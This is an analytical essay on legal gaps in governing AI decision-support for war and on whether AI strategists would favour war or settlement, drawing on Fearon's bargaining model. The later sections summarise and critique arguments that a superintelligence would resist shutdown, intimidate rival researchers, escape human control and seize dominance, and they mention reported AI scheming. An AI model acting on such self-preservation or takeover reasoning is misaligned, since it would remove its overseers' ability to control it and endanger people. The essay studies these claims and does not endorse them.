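The European Union's AI Act is binding and carries penalties, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to whoever carries out the activity, whether a ministry or a contractor. The Act therefore does not cover the adviser if the prime minister's office uses it only for national security.

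If a military AI system also has civilian customers, its provider must still comply with the Act, according to the recitals, which explain how to read it. Defence and security bodies, however, remain free to use the system for their own purposes. The company behind the underlying model must also document it and, if the model is among the most powerful, assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties may improve the model, but they do not restrict what a government can ask it about military matters, such as a neighbour's missiles.

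The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence from the convention. Article 3(2) lets a state exempt activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. A critic could argue that using an AI adviser to launch an unlawful strike fails that condition. The government would reply that the adviser is a matter of national defence, which Article 3(4) excludes unconditionally, and it would probably win.

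The drafters in both organisations wrote these exclusions deliberately, and the EU's treaties leave national security to its members. This supports Erskine and Miller's point about sovereignty more than their point about imagination.

### Declarations with a wider reach

Erskine and Miller are least convincing when they class the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States unveiled in February 2023, with the texts that concern only weapons. Its definition of AI, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces, includes "generating recommendations", and the declaration asks for senior oversight of all high-consequence applications, whether or not they are weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023), one of whom helped draft the declaration, explain in *The Political Declaration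 on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that "military AI capabilities" covers everything from weapons to payroll software, including decision-support systems for defence leaders at all levels.

A government that followed the Declaration would define what the adviser is for, test it throughout its life and be able to switch it off. It would also train users to resist *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

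However, the Declaration is not legally binding, and it asks states to have their *military organisations* adopt these measures, so an adviser in a prime minister's civilian office might fall outside it. Its drafters also singled out international humanitarian law and did not name the Charter, so the measures mostly concern how to fight lawfully and very little concerns whether to fight. Erskine and Miller are right on that point. Some 32 states had endorsed the Declaration by 1 November 2023 and 45 by the middle of that month, when Wang noted China's absence in the South China Morning Post. The State Department listed 58 a year later.

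The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, describes the series as an attempt to move beyond the narrower talks on weapons. The first summit brought about 2,000 delegates to The Hague in February 2023, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). Its outcome document, a Call to Action published as REAIM (2023), never mentions weapons. The participants noted that AI can "shape and impact decision making" and promised that humans would remain responsible for the decisions. Critics quoted in iTnews Asia's *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* complained that the text ignored the risk of AI escalating a conflict. The text does list unintended escalation as a concern, but it contains no measure to deal with it.

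GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) lists 57 states that endorsed the Call to Action, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. iTnews Asia put the number above 60. Both counts include the United States and China.

The Blueprint for Action from Seoul, REAIM (2024), comes closest to addressing the resort to force. It lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold of conflict among the risks, and includes the UN Charter in the applicable law. But the decision-support systems it singles out for special attention are those "for combat operations", so it is unclear whether the prime minister's adviser is among them. The Blueprint would clearly be relevant if the adviser had recommended a nuclear strike, because it calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions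 on nuclear use. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) records that 61 states supported the Blueprint, which it calls a declarative document. The United States was one of them, but China was not.

The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, shortly after Erskine and Miller published their article. Its *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) is no longer limited to combat operations. It says that AI-enabled decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that states should keep audit trails, investigate incidents and set up clear chains of command. It mentions the possible arrival of artificial superintelligence, but not the Charter or nuclear weapons. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsing states, including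 only three of the nine countries with nuclear weapons (Britain, France and Pakistan).

So the summit texts covered decision support better as the most powerful states dropped out. Three summits are too few to show that one caused the other, and the United States changed presidents between the second and the third. Still, the states most likely to build such an adviser are now largely absent from the text that describes it best.

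| Instrument | Binding? | What it covers | Does it reach the adviser? | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Yes | Any threat or use of force by a state | It reaches the strike, with no separate rule on advice | Application and enforcement |
| Weapons review (Article 36) | Yes, for parties to the Protocol | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | Lawyers disagree | Possibly scope; otherwise application and enforcement |
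| Working text of the UN expert group | No | Weapons that select and engage targets | No | Scope |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Inside the Pentagon only | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | No | Scope |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU | AI systems and models, except exclusively military, defence or national security uses | No, though the model's maker may have duties | Scope |
| Council of Europe AI convention | For states that ratify it, once in force | AI and human rights, except national defence | No | Scope |
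| Political Declaration (2023) | No | All military AI, including decision support | Yes, if the armed forces run it | Enforcement; scope for a civilian office |
| The Hague Call to Action (2023) | No | Military AI in general | Only in broad terms | Application and enforcement |
| Seoul Blueprint (2024) | No | Military AI, with stress on decision support for combat | Partly; clearly for nuclear use | Scope in part; enforcement |
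| A Coruña Pathways (2026) | No | Military AI, including all decision support | Yes | Enforcement |

The binding AI laws do not cover the AI adviser, and the texts that do are non-binding, so a state can break its promises under them without breaking the law. Only the UN Charter both binds states and applies to this case, and it applies only at the last moment, when the prime minister gives the order.

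### Rules that are hard to apply to a language model

The adviser's three paragraphs may not match whatever process ranked the strike first, even though they look like the reasons that a claim of self-defence requires. This is because a language model composes an explanation in the same way as it composes everything else.

The prime minister can give her own reasons, and a court could judge those without examining the model, just as it can judge a minister who relied on a spy chief without knowing how the spy chief thinks. The model's opacity becomes a serious legal problem when the prime minister has no independent grounds for her decision. If the model had drawn on thousands of intercepted messages that no official had read, for example, she could only repeat its conclusion.

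A review also needs a system that stays the same after it passes. A missile that passes in January is the same missile in June, but by then the company behind an AI adviser may have replaced its model twice. The contractor may also have rewritten the adviser's standing instructions or connected it to a new database. Any of these changes can alter the adviser's recommendations.

If reviewers tested the adviser in 300 invented crises and it never recommended an unlawful strike, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would recommend one in fewer than about 1 per cent of real crises, provided that real crises resemble the invented ones. A system with a 1 per cent failure rate would pass all 300 tests only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This level of confidence is modest for a decision about war, and it applies only to the version tested, so the reviewers would need to repeat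 the tests after each update.

The Political Declaration addresses part of this problem. For systems that keep learning or updating, it asks states to check, for instance by monitoring, that critical safety features have not deteriorated. It also asks that every system have explicit, well-defined uses, and Steene and Jenks explain that a vaguer purpose makes unintended results more likely. That requirement suits a program that reads radar signals but hardly suits a language model, which people buy because it will attempt almost any question. A government could freeze one version and permit only certain questions, but it would then be using an older model with fewer features. That drawback is part of the obstacle, and a state that cared enough could accept it.

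### The missing record

States usually keep written records of how they decided to go to war. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British public inquiry could reconstruct much of the government's reasoning from minutes, intelligence assessments and Tony Blair's private notes to George W. Bush. The political scientist Sarah Logan, whose work Erskine and Miller summarise, argues that democracies depend on such documents to hold leaders to account for unjust or illegal wars. She worries that AI will replace a documented process with one that nobody can reconstruct.

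Her unusual remedy is to apply the rules of evidence in international criminal law rather than ask engineers to make the model transparent. These rules allow judges to apportion responsibility when internal records are missing and they cannot be certain what happened. A prosecutor in the test case might rely on who bought the AI adviser, who attended the meeting, what other warnings were available and how fast the order followed.

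The record need not be lost. Software can log every question and answer with the exact time, and the A Coruña text calls for audit trails. If the log survives, investigators would know exactly what the prime minister asked and could see whether she pressed the adviser on alternatives. They would not learn why the model recommended the strike, or why she believed it. The minutes might also be thinner, because officials who once argued a case on paper may now just attach the output. And officials of the government under investigation would decide whether to switch the logging on, keep the files and release them.

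### Developer, integrator and user

Several organisations help produce the adviser's recommendation. In Erskine and Miller's collection, Müller and colleagues draw attention to *integrators*, the people who link a system's developers to its political and military users. In the test case, the integrator is the contractor, which chose the databases, wrote the standing instructions and decided how the options would appear on the screen.

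If the strike turns out to have been a terrible mistake, the developer can say that it trained a general-purpose model and never saw the intelligence. The contractor can say that it delivered what the government ordered, and the prime minister can say that she relied on a tool her own experts had approved. All three may be telling the truth, and each may have lacked the knowledge that would have exposed the error.

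Company rules do not close this gap. Meta's policy forbade military use of Llama, but Erskine and Miller report that Meta let partners apply their own, more permissive policies to versions they built from the model. Hammond-Errey argues that dependence on a few American technology companies could undermine the autonomy of the states that use their systems. A small ally, for example, might be unable to investigate one of its own decisions without a foreign company's help.

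The state remains responsible in any case, but it is hard to blame individuals or find out what to fix. Osoba, also writing in the collection, wants a minimum governance standard for organisations that mix people and AI in this way, so that somebody in them expects to answer for the result.

### No inspector

Some arms treaties let inspectors visit a site and count or sample what they find. No comparable inspectorate exists for military AI, and its work would be harder because a satellite cannot photograph a language model and a government can copy or delete one in minutes.

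The existing texts do not provide for such a body. Under the Political Declaration, a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit its systems, but according to Steene and Jenks, the drafters did not intend to let anyone outside the state's defence establishment do so. The A Coruña text suggests voluntary exchanges about policies and methods, subject to national security. Arrangements for civilian AI go slightly further. The Belfer Center notes that under the G7's Hiroshima process, companies can voluntarily report on how they follow a shared code of conduct, through a scheme run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies.

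Outsiders may not be able to read the rules a military sets for itself. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new doctrine on choosing targets, which envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that the document is unclassified but unpublished, and that the public can read only the 2018 edition. It would presumably be much harder to learn about a cabinet's private AI adviser than about a manual for the whole armed forces.

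### Whether this is a gap in the law

Defenders of existing law have a good reply to much of this. No treaty regulates the maps, briefing papers or private consultants that leaders have relied on before wars, yet nobody concludes that those wars fell outside the law. Likewise, these AI rules do not cover systems that advise leaders, but that does not affect whether a strike is lawful.

This argument answers the claim that the law on the use of force has a gap in scope. It is a weaker answer to Erskine and Miller, who are concerned with regulation and with what happens before force is used. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, even though the airline would owe compensation after a crash. Nobody has to certify an AI system before it advises on a war, unless lawyers come to agree that a weapons review covers it. Human advisers aren't certified either, but a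 prime minister can cross-examine them and check their past advice. A model's mistakes can also appear simultaneously in every ministry that has licensed it, which a human adviser's do not.

Part of the gap in applying existing rules remains. Deeks would put the burden of proof on a state that attacked by mistake, so an opaque AI adviser is a liability for the government that relied on it. A court does not need to understand the model to find that the government did not understand it. Preserving frozen versions of the model and complete logs would narrow the gap further. The gap would remain where a government acted in good faith, tested carefully and kept full records, but still could not explain why the model predicted an attack.

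Nearly all of the enforcement gap remains. Everybody could see that Russia had invaded Ukraine, but a claim of mistaken self-defence depends on what a government knew and how carefully it had checked. When the government has relied on the AI adviser, the evidence on both points is on servers that belong to it and its contractors. The neighbour it bombed can photograph the craters, but can find out whether anybody tested the adviser only if that government chooses to open its files.

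## The case that an AI strategist will favour war

The gaps in regulation would matter less if governments could rely on AI systems to recommend restraint. Several writers expect the opposite, even from systems that work as designed. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. Designers or users give a strategy-selecting system the goal of gaining an advantage over an adversary.
2. In many crises, force brings the largest gain that the system can measure.
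3. The costs that restrain human leaders, such as fear, grief, moral aversion to killing and the danger to their own lives, are missing from the system's objective or badly measured.
4. The system ranks courses of action by measured gain minus measured cost.

Therefore, in those crises, the system ranks war first.

The conclusion follows only if the costs that the system does count, such as aircraft and munitions, are too small to cancel the extra gain from force. Even then, it shows only that the system would rank a plan that uses force first. A leader can still reject that plan, unless the government has authorised the system to act without approval.

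### Why its holders accept the premises

Advantage is an attractive goal partly because it is easy to measure. Turchin and Denkenberger point out in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that a war ends in a win or a loss. Planners can also track progress through rough proxies, such as the resources each side controls. A crisis that diplomats settle early gives them much less to measure. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe a scenario in which officials give AI systems intelligence about an opponent and ask for the most promising plan. Somebody has to define "promising", and a defence ministry will probably define it as beating the opponent.

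Turchin and Denkenberger cite a 2016 model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares to support the claim that force gains most. In the model, rational agents cooperate only while doing so gains them more than taking resources by force or other means. Turchin and Denkenberger add that a system built for war will be better at violence than at negotiation, so it will tend to solve problems violently. A system short of time may also settle for "simpler and more brutal decisions", which take less computation to plan.

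This premise is weaker than it looks. The 2016 model also implies that agents will cooperate whenever cooperation benefits them more. Turchin and Denkenberger repeat the Prussian war theorist Clausewitz's warning that war is always harder than expected, and a planner that allowed for this would expect to gain less from force. AI might even broker peace treaties, which *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, calls unlikely but worth exploring. Bargaining theorists object more generally that war destroys things the two sides could have divided between them.

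The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war* argues that the human desire to survive can lead people to diplomacy, and that AI has no such instinct. A minister who orders an attack on a nuclear power may live in a city that the other side would hit in return, whereas a planning program loses nothing if its forecast is wrong. The program's designers can get figures for fuel use and aircraft losses from a database, but they would have to invent one for grief.

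Turchin and Denkenberger, however, count self-preservation among the drives that push AI *towards* war. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, leaves open whether AI has such a drive, though reported cases of scheming and deception indicate that it can act as if it did, perhaps through mimicry. The two views may apply to different systems. An adviser with no stake in its own survival has no personal reason to avoid a nuclear war, while an autonomous agent that protects itself has one only if the war would destroy it. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an agent with its own energy supply and a safe location might gain from a catastrophe that eliminated its rivals.

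The argument fits search-based planners best. It fits today's language models less well, because they may not calculate scores at all and probably don't pursue advantage unless a user asks them to. They have also learned from a vast amount of human writing about the horror of war, which may lead them to consider some of the losses that a planner's score leaves out, though only experiments can show how much difference this makes.

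### One missing cost

Suppose a rival state has seized a disputed island, and a planning system scores three responses by subtracting measured losses from gains. Negotiation scores 35 (40 minus 5), a blockade 40 (55 minus 15) and a strike 45 (70 minus 25), so the system ranks the strike first.

The designers left out nuclear war. Suppose they now count it as a loss of 3,000 points, and that a strike has a 1 per cent chance of causing it and a blockade a 0.2 per cent chance. The expected loss from nuclear war is then 30 points for the strike (0.01 × 3,000) and 6 points for the blockade (0.002 × 3,000).

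| Course of action | Gain | Measured cost | First score | Chance of nuclear war | Expected loss | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 40 | 5 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Blockade | 55 | 15 | 40 | 0.2% | 6 | 34 |
| Strike | 70 | 25 | 45 | 1% | 30 | 15 |

Negotiation now ranks first, and the strike has dropped from first to last. The system originally favoured the strike because its objective lacked one entry, not because anyone had made it aggressive. The arithmetic was correct both times, so an auditor who checked only the calculations would have approved the original recommendation.

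The example also counts against the idea that AI favours war by nature, since the same program with the same goal recommends talks once the entry is included. It does not show that real planning systems leave out nuclear war. Nor does it show that force usually brings the largest gain, because the gains were invented on that assumption.

### Putting the missing costs back

The obvious objection is that designers can add any missing considerations. A competent team working for a nuclear-armed state would think of nuclear war, and a government could forbid certain options however well they score. This is a good answer for losses such as casualties and reduced trade, because past wars provide figures to work from.

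That answer is much weaker for rare catastrophes, because their probability is the hardest number to estimate and may decide the result. Suppose the blockade's nuclear risk stays at a fifth of the strike's. If the strike's risk is 1 per cent, negotiation scores highest, as in the table. At 0.5 per cent, the blockade scores highest, with 37 points, and at 0.1 per cent the strike does, with 42. Experts who disagreed only about whether the strike's risk was 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent would get opposite advice from the same system.

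Past crises cannot settle a disagreement of this size. The strike ranks first whenever its risk of nuclear war is below about 0.21 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk was that low, analysts would need records of more than 1,400 comparable crises, none of which led to nuclear war. Expert judgement is no more reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. At one in three, the expected loss in the example would be 1,000 points instead of 30.

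The size of the loss is partly a moral judgement, and a loss of 300 points instead of 3,000 would make the strike rank first again. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that leaders might accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction to avoid a 99 per cent chance of losing a war, because those who fight wars often see them as struggles for existence. If the gamble removed the danger of defeat entirely, it would make sense to anyone who considered extinction less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.99 ÷ 0.10). Most people would surely consider extinction far worse than that. But a system that reflected such leaders' priorities could count the catastrophe as a loss and still recommend the risk.

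Competition may also discourage designers from adding heavy penalties. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that an AI system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, and they expect less constrained systems to win out. A ministry might likewise reduce the penalty for nuclear war after its cautious system lost a few exercises. But the pressure is probably weaker than in business, because a state that underestimates the harm of nuclear war would also suffer that harm.

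Uncertainty does not necessarily favour the strike, because designers can use the highest plausible risk instead of their best guess. In the example, that leads to negotiation. But a rival could then win concessions by making nuclear war look likely.

### Cheaper wars for leaders

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that AI could make leaders more willing to go to war, even if the AI itself does not favour it. Public support for a war tends to fall as casualties rise, but with autonomous weapons an aggressive state could attack without endangering its own soldiers. Remotely controlled weapons already offer some of this advantage, but they need human operators and an enemy can jam them. Leaders could also blame war crimes on faulty software. And because nobody has much experience of automated warfare, governments would find it harder to judge their chances, so one of them might wrongly expect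 to win.

This version is about autonomous weapons, some of which already exist, and the people who command them, but such weapons also change the numbers that advisers work with. If robots cut the cost of the strike in the example from 25 to 10, its corrected score would double from 15 to 30. Negotiation would still score higher, at 35, and the strike would overtake it only if the cost of striking fell below 5. A lower cost therefore matters most where the other risks are small, such as when a strong state considers attacking a weak neighbour that has no nuclear weapons and no powerful allies.

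The argument assumes that the prospect of losing their own soldiers is a primary reason leaders avoid war, which is doubtful. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a dissertation from the RAND School of Public Policy in the United States, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on the Russian public's support for military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. Moral arguments had the most influence. The evidence comes from only one country, and Russian public opinion may do little to restrain the Kremlin. The finding weakens the claim that voters would tolerate more wars if robots did the fighting, but leaders might still find robots tempting.

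The dissertation also recommends that the United States use technology to improve its prospects of success and make mobilisation cheaper, rather than to make fighting cheaper, because this would make its commitments more credible and so deter aggression. Machines that fought only each other would be a major improvement on present warfare, according to *TASRA*, although drones capable of this are not far from being able to kill people on a mass scale. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a 2025 article by researchers at RAND, likewise describes possible paths to conflict but considers war unlikely.

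### A drive to militarise

Turchin and Denkenberger make a much stronger claim about *superintelligence*, meaning future AI systems that improve themselves until they far exceed human abilities. They argue that such a system would aim to militarise, almost whatever its final goal. This extends a 2008 argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that almost any goal would give such a system certain intermediate aims, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. These aims are called *convergent* because systems with very different final goals would all come to have them.

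The argument starts with a system that aims to survive in the long term or has goals that cover the whole Earth. Its goals will conflict with those of its creators, who might switch it off, and with those of states, rival research teams and other AI systems. To achieve its goals, it must be able to defeat these opponents, so it needs weapons.

A benevolent system would have the same need, because it would aim to protect people everywhere from other AI systems. It might accept some deaths to do so, and Turchin and Denkenberger compare this with communists who justified millions of victims by the happiness of future generations. Two benevolent systems could also arm against each other, since each could fake the source code it offered as proof of its intentions. Preparing for war might then displace the original goal, as Turchin and Denkenberger believe happened in the Soviet Union, which spent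 vast sums on its armed forces instead of on workers' welfare.

How violent this becomes depends on the leading system's head start. A system far ahead of everyone might disarm its rivals without killing anyone, while closely matched systems would invest more in destructive weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that if 1,000 teams succeeded in building general AI at random times within a year, the median gap between the first success and the second would be around eight hours. They admit that most existing teams are not trying to build general AI, so the real gap could be much longer.

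Their definition of militarisation is very broad, covering any instrument "able to kill the opponent or change his will without negotiations" as well as strategies for winning global dominance. They expect an AI system to take actions such as erasing a rival team's hard drives and phoning its researchers late at night to intimidate them. A system could therefore militarise in their sense without starting what most people would call a war.

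The weakest step in the argument is the one from having rivals to fighting them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even an acquisitive superintelligence with no concern for people may hold back. If people can move from one such system to another, each has an incentive to limit what it takes from them. A patient system that has trapped everybody still gains by keeping humanity productive, much as a far-sighted dictator does. This gives little comfort if the system is short-sighted or no longer needs anything that people produce.

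Turchin and Denkenberger consider a related objection, that a superintelligence would foresee how militarisation could distort its values and would keep it in check. They reply that this works only if there is a single system. Scientists predicted the nuclear arms race in 1945, but it went ahead because no side controlled what the others did. Their reply is fair for arms races but less persuasive for war, since the nuclear powers built enormous arsenals and never used them on each other.

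### Superintelligence as a weapon and as a combatant

Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, distinguish two kinds of war involving an artificial superintelligence (ASI). In an *ASI-enabled* war, a state uses the system to seek global domination, and the system may do exactly what the state's leaders ask. In an *ASI-directed* war, the system has escaped human control and seeks domination for itself. The first kind could lead to the second, because the system might turn on its owner once it had defeated everyone else.

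A superintelligence would clearly appeal to a state, since it could help with espionage, logistics, cyber attacks and the design of new weapons. It is less clear that a state would use it for conquest rather than deterrence. Carayannis and Draper largely assume that it would, citing powers such as the British Empire that sought domination through superior technology.

Other governments might attack a country to stop it from developing superintelligence. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks it more likely than not that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage over all others. It could then break any promise it had made, so its rivals could have a self-interested case for attacking first. Turchin and Denkenberger mention AI facilities, chip factories and scientists as possible targets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also predicts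 that a country developing superintelligence would provoke conflict with its adversaries, but suggests that fear of such a conflict might be enough to enforce a ban, once political leaders understood the danger. Human governments could start such a preventive war without any AI system recommending it.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, imagines a war between autonomous agents that states have put in charge of their defences. In May 2030, an American system takes total control of national security. Within 12 hours, its Chinese counterpart calculates a threat of nearly 100 per cent and responds worldwide. The two systems destroy each other and almost all advanced technology, leaving the survivors in roughly seventeenth-century living conditions. The story depends on the premise about missing costs, because a system that gave enough weight to the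 loss of civilisation would have had strong reason to hold back. That loss is also among the costs its designers would be least likely to forget.

Carayannis and Draper rely heavily on Turchin and Denkenberger when they discuss war directed by a superintelligence itself, so their article adds little independent support for the claim that such a system would be driven to militarise. Their own contribution is a reply to people who hope to build good values into the system, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has proposed altruism as a core goal. They argue that politicians would rewrite such values to suit themselves or their country. Hasty changes could give the system contradictory goals and make it distrust the people who had altered it, and it might become hostile as a result.

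The political part of this reply is plausible, since the Pentagon has already fallen out with Anthropic over the terms for using Claude. The rest is speculation about a kind of system nobody has built. Contradictory goals might make a superintelligence hostile, but they might just as easily make it unreliable, and a government would have good reason not to use an unreliable system in war.

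## The case that a capable strategist will prefer a settlement

Wars kill people, wreck ports and factories, and use up money that either side could have spent on something else. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight despite these losses. If both sides expect such losses, they could agree in advance on roughly the division they expect the war to produce, and share what the fighting would have destroyed. An AI system that is good at strategy should therefore usually recommend a deal.

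Fearon accepted that rational states sometimes fight, and he wanted to know what stops them from reaching a deal. He criticised explanations that show only why war looked attractive to one side. The argument that an AI strategist will favour war has the same weakness, because people who make it compare the gains from force with the losses and rarely consider what the other side would have conceded to avoid the fight.

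### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and each side suffers damage worth 10. On average, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Together they get 80, although they could have divided 100.

A should therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives it more than 50. B should prefer any that leaves it more than 30, so A's share must be below 70. Every share for A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both sides, and these settlements make up the *bargaining range*. If p is A's chance of winning and each side's cost of war is measured as a fraction of the prize, the range runs from p minus A's cost to p plus B's cost.

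The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, so some settlement exists whenever war is costly. If A is stronger, it gets a better deal but has no more reason to fight. At a 90 per cent chance of winning, the range moves up to between 80 and 100. Lower costs narrow the range but do not close it. If robots cut each side's cost from 10 to 2, both sides would still prefer any share for A between 58 and 62 to war, though a small misjudgement could now push a demand outside the range.

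Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. Both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They must not enjoy gambling, so that half the territory for certain is at least as good to them as an even chance of all or nothing. And they must be able to divide what they are fighting over.

The last assumption looks doubtful for a throne or a holy site, which are hard to divide. Fearon replies that states can usually add money or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Nationalism has since made such trades harder, but Fearon attributes this more to domestic politics than to the nature of land. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a bargaining range exists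 even when states cannot divide the prize. Two states could toss a coin for a holy site and avoid the losses of a war, but the loser might fight anyway.

### When the objective is to beat the other side

In this model, each side cares about what it ends up with. A planning system that has to gain an advantage over an adversary may instead maximise its own side's result minus the other side's.

War gives A 50 and B 30, so A's expected lead is 20. A peaceful split of 60 for A and 40 for B gives A the same lead. A system that maximises A's lead will reject any split that gives A less than 60, and one that maximises B's lead will reject any that gives A more than 60. The range of acceptable settlements, which ran from 50 to 70, shrinks to 60, where both systems are indifferent between peace and war. The destruction no longer deters either system from fighting, because each counts the other side's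 losses as gains that offset its own losses.

Milder rivalry narrows the range of settlements less. If each system counts a point gained by the other side as half a point lost, the range runs from about 57 to 63. If only A's system maximises its lead while B cares about its own share, settlements between 60 and 70 remain. An objective that rewards only total victory would be worse than any of these, because a system that places no value on holding part of the territory will always prefer a 60 per cent chance of the whole to any division of it.

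This failure is realistic for AI, since many of the games developers have used to train strategic programs have a winner and a loser and nothing to divide. A planner trained on war games like these would never have encountered a deal that helped both players. But people choose the objective and the training games, and can change them, just as they choose whether to include the costs discussed in the previous section. The problem is harder when a government has a good reason to care about its lead, namely that a rival that gains more this year may be able to demand more next year.

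### What each side knows and hides

Suppose next that both sides care only about their own results, but A's new AI system estimates A's chance of winning at 85 per cent while B still believes it is 60 per cent. A now expects 85 − 10 = 75 from war and demands at least that much. B still expects 30, so it will let A have at most 70. No division satisfies both, so they fight.

The range of settlements acceptable to both sides disappears only when the two estimates differ by more than the sides' combined losses from fighting, which are 20 points here. If A's system had estimated 75 per cent, A would have settled for 65, and shares between 65 and 70 would have suited both sides.

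Fearon then asks why A does not show B its evidence. Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, and sharing it would spare both the losses of fighting. But A also wants a good deal, so it would claim 85 per cent even if its system had estimated 60, and B knows this. Proving the estimate can also be difficult. If A's system has found a flaw in B's air-defence software, A can convince B only by revealing the flaw, which B will then repair.

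In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and about its own recently reformed army. It could not share what it knew, because the Russians would not have believed its claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining its plan would have ruined the surprise.

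A state can make its claims more believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but such signals increase the danger of war. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

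*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the mathematical models, distinguishes secrets about how much a state minds fighting from secrets about how strong it is. If both sides agree that one of them would win 60 per cent of the time, a mediator can propose a 60–40 split without knowing how much either side minds fighting, because each gets what it would expect to win in a war without having to fight. When strength itself is secret, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong state will settle only for a large share, and if claiming to be strong were enough to get that share, every weak state would make the same claim. The procedure therefore has to attach some risk of war to large demands. Military AI adds to this more dangerous kind of secrecy, since satellite images can show how many tanks a state has but not how good its AI is.

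A capable strategist may also deliberately risk war. Suppose both sides accept the 60 per cent figure, but A does not know whether war would cost B 10 or only 2. B will concede up to 70 if its cost is 10 and up to 62 if its cost is 2. A can safely ask for 62, or ask for 70 and get a war worth 50 to A if it has guessed wrong. If A thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that B's cost is high, the larger demand is worth 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65 on average. A system that maximises A's expected result would recommend asking for 70 and accept a one-in-four risk of war. Better calculation would not change that recommendation, but better information about B would.

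*War Is in the Error Term* argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, the accuracy of a system that forecasts wars will have a limit that more data about past crises cannot remove.

### Promises that a stronger state would break

War can also be rational when both sides have complete information. Suppose two sides, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 100 in each of two years. A war now would decide who gets the prize in both years, and each side would lose a total of 10 from the fighting itself. A has an 80 per cent chance of winning this year, but B is developing a weapon that will cut A's chance to 20 per cent next year.

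War now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to A. If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year B will be strong, and war will be worth 80 − 10 = 70 to B, so B will leave A at most 30. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 to A, which is less than the 150 from war, so A attacks.

Both sides would have been better off if A had received 80 in each year. A would have had 160 instead of 150, and B would have had 40 instead of the 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 it expects from the war. But next year B could demand at least 70 and would have no reason to settle for 20. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a settlement that both sides prefer fails because one side could not be trusted to keep it later. On Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack.

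The shift in power has to be large for A to attack. In this example A attacks only if its chance next year falls below 40 per cent, so a drop from 80 to 50 would leave room for a deal. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately, including wars over territory that would strengthen whoever held it. Slower changes give the two sides time to adjust their bargain. In this respect AI is dangerous if it suddenly improves a state's prospects, and much less so if it changes military strength over decades.

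An advantage in striking first can also prevent a settlement. Suppose A would win 75 per cent of the time if it attacked first but only 45 per cent if B did. A can get 75 − 10 = 65 by attacking, so it will accept no less than 65 to stay at peace. B can get 55 − 10 = 45 by attacking, so it will leave A at most 55. No agreement gives both sides a reason to hold back, even though a division near the middle would be better for both than fighting. Software that could disable an enemy's command network within minutes might create such an advantage. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own, since European states had the same weapons in the years before July 1914 and stayed at peace. He thinks they more often narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept and make the other problems harder to solve.

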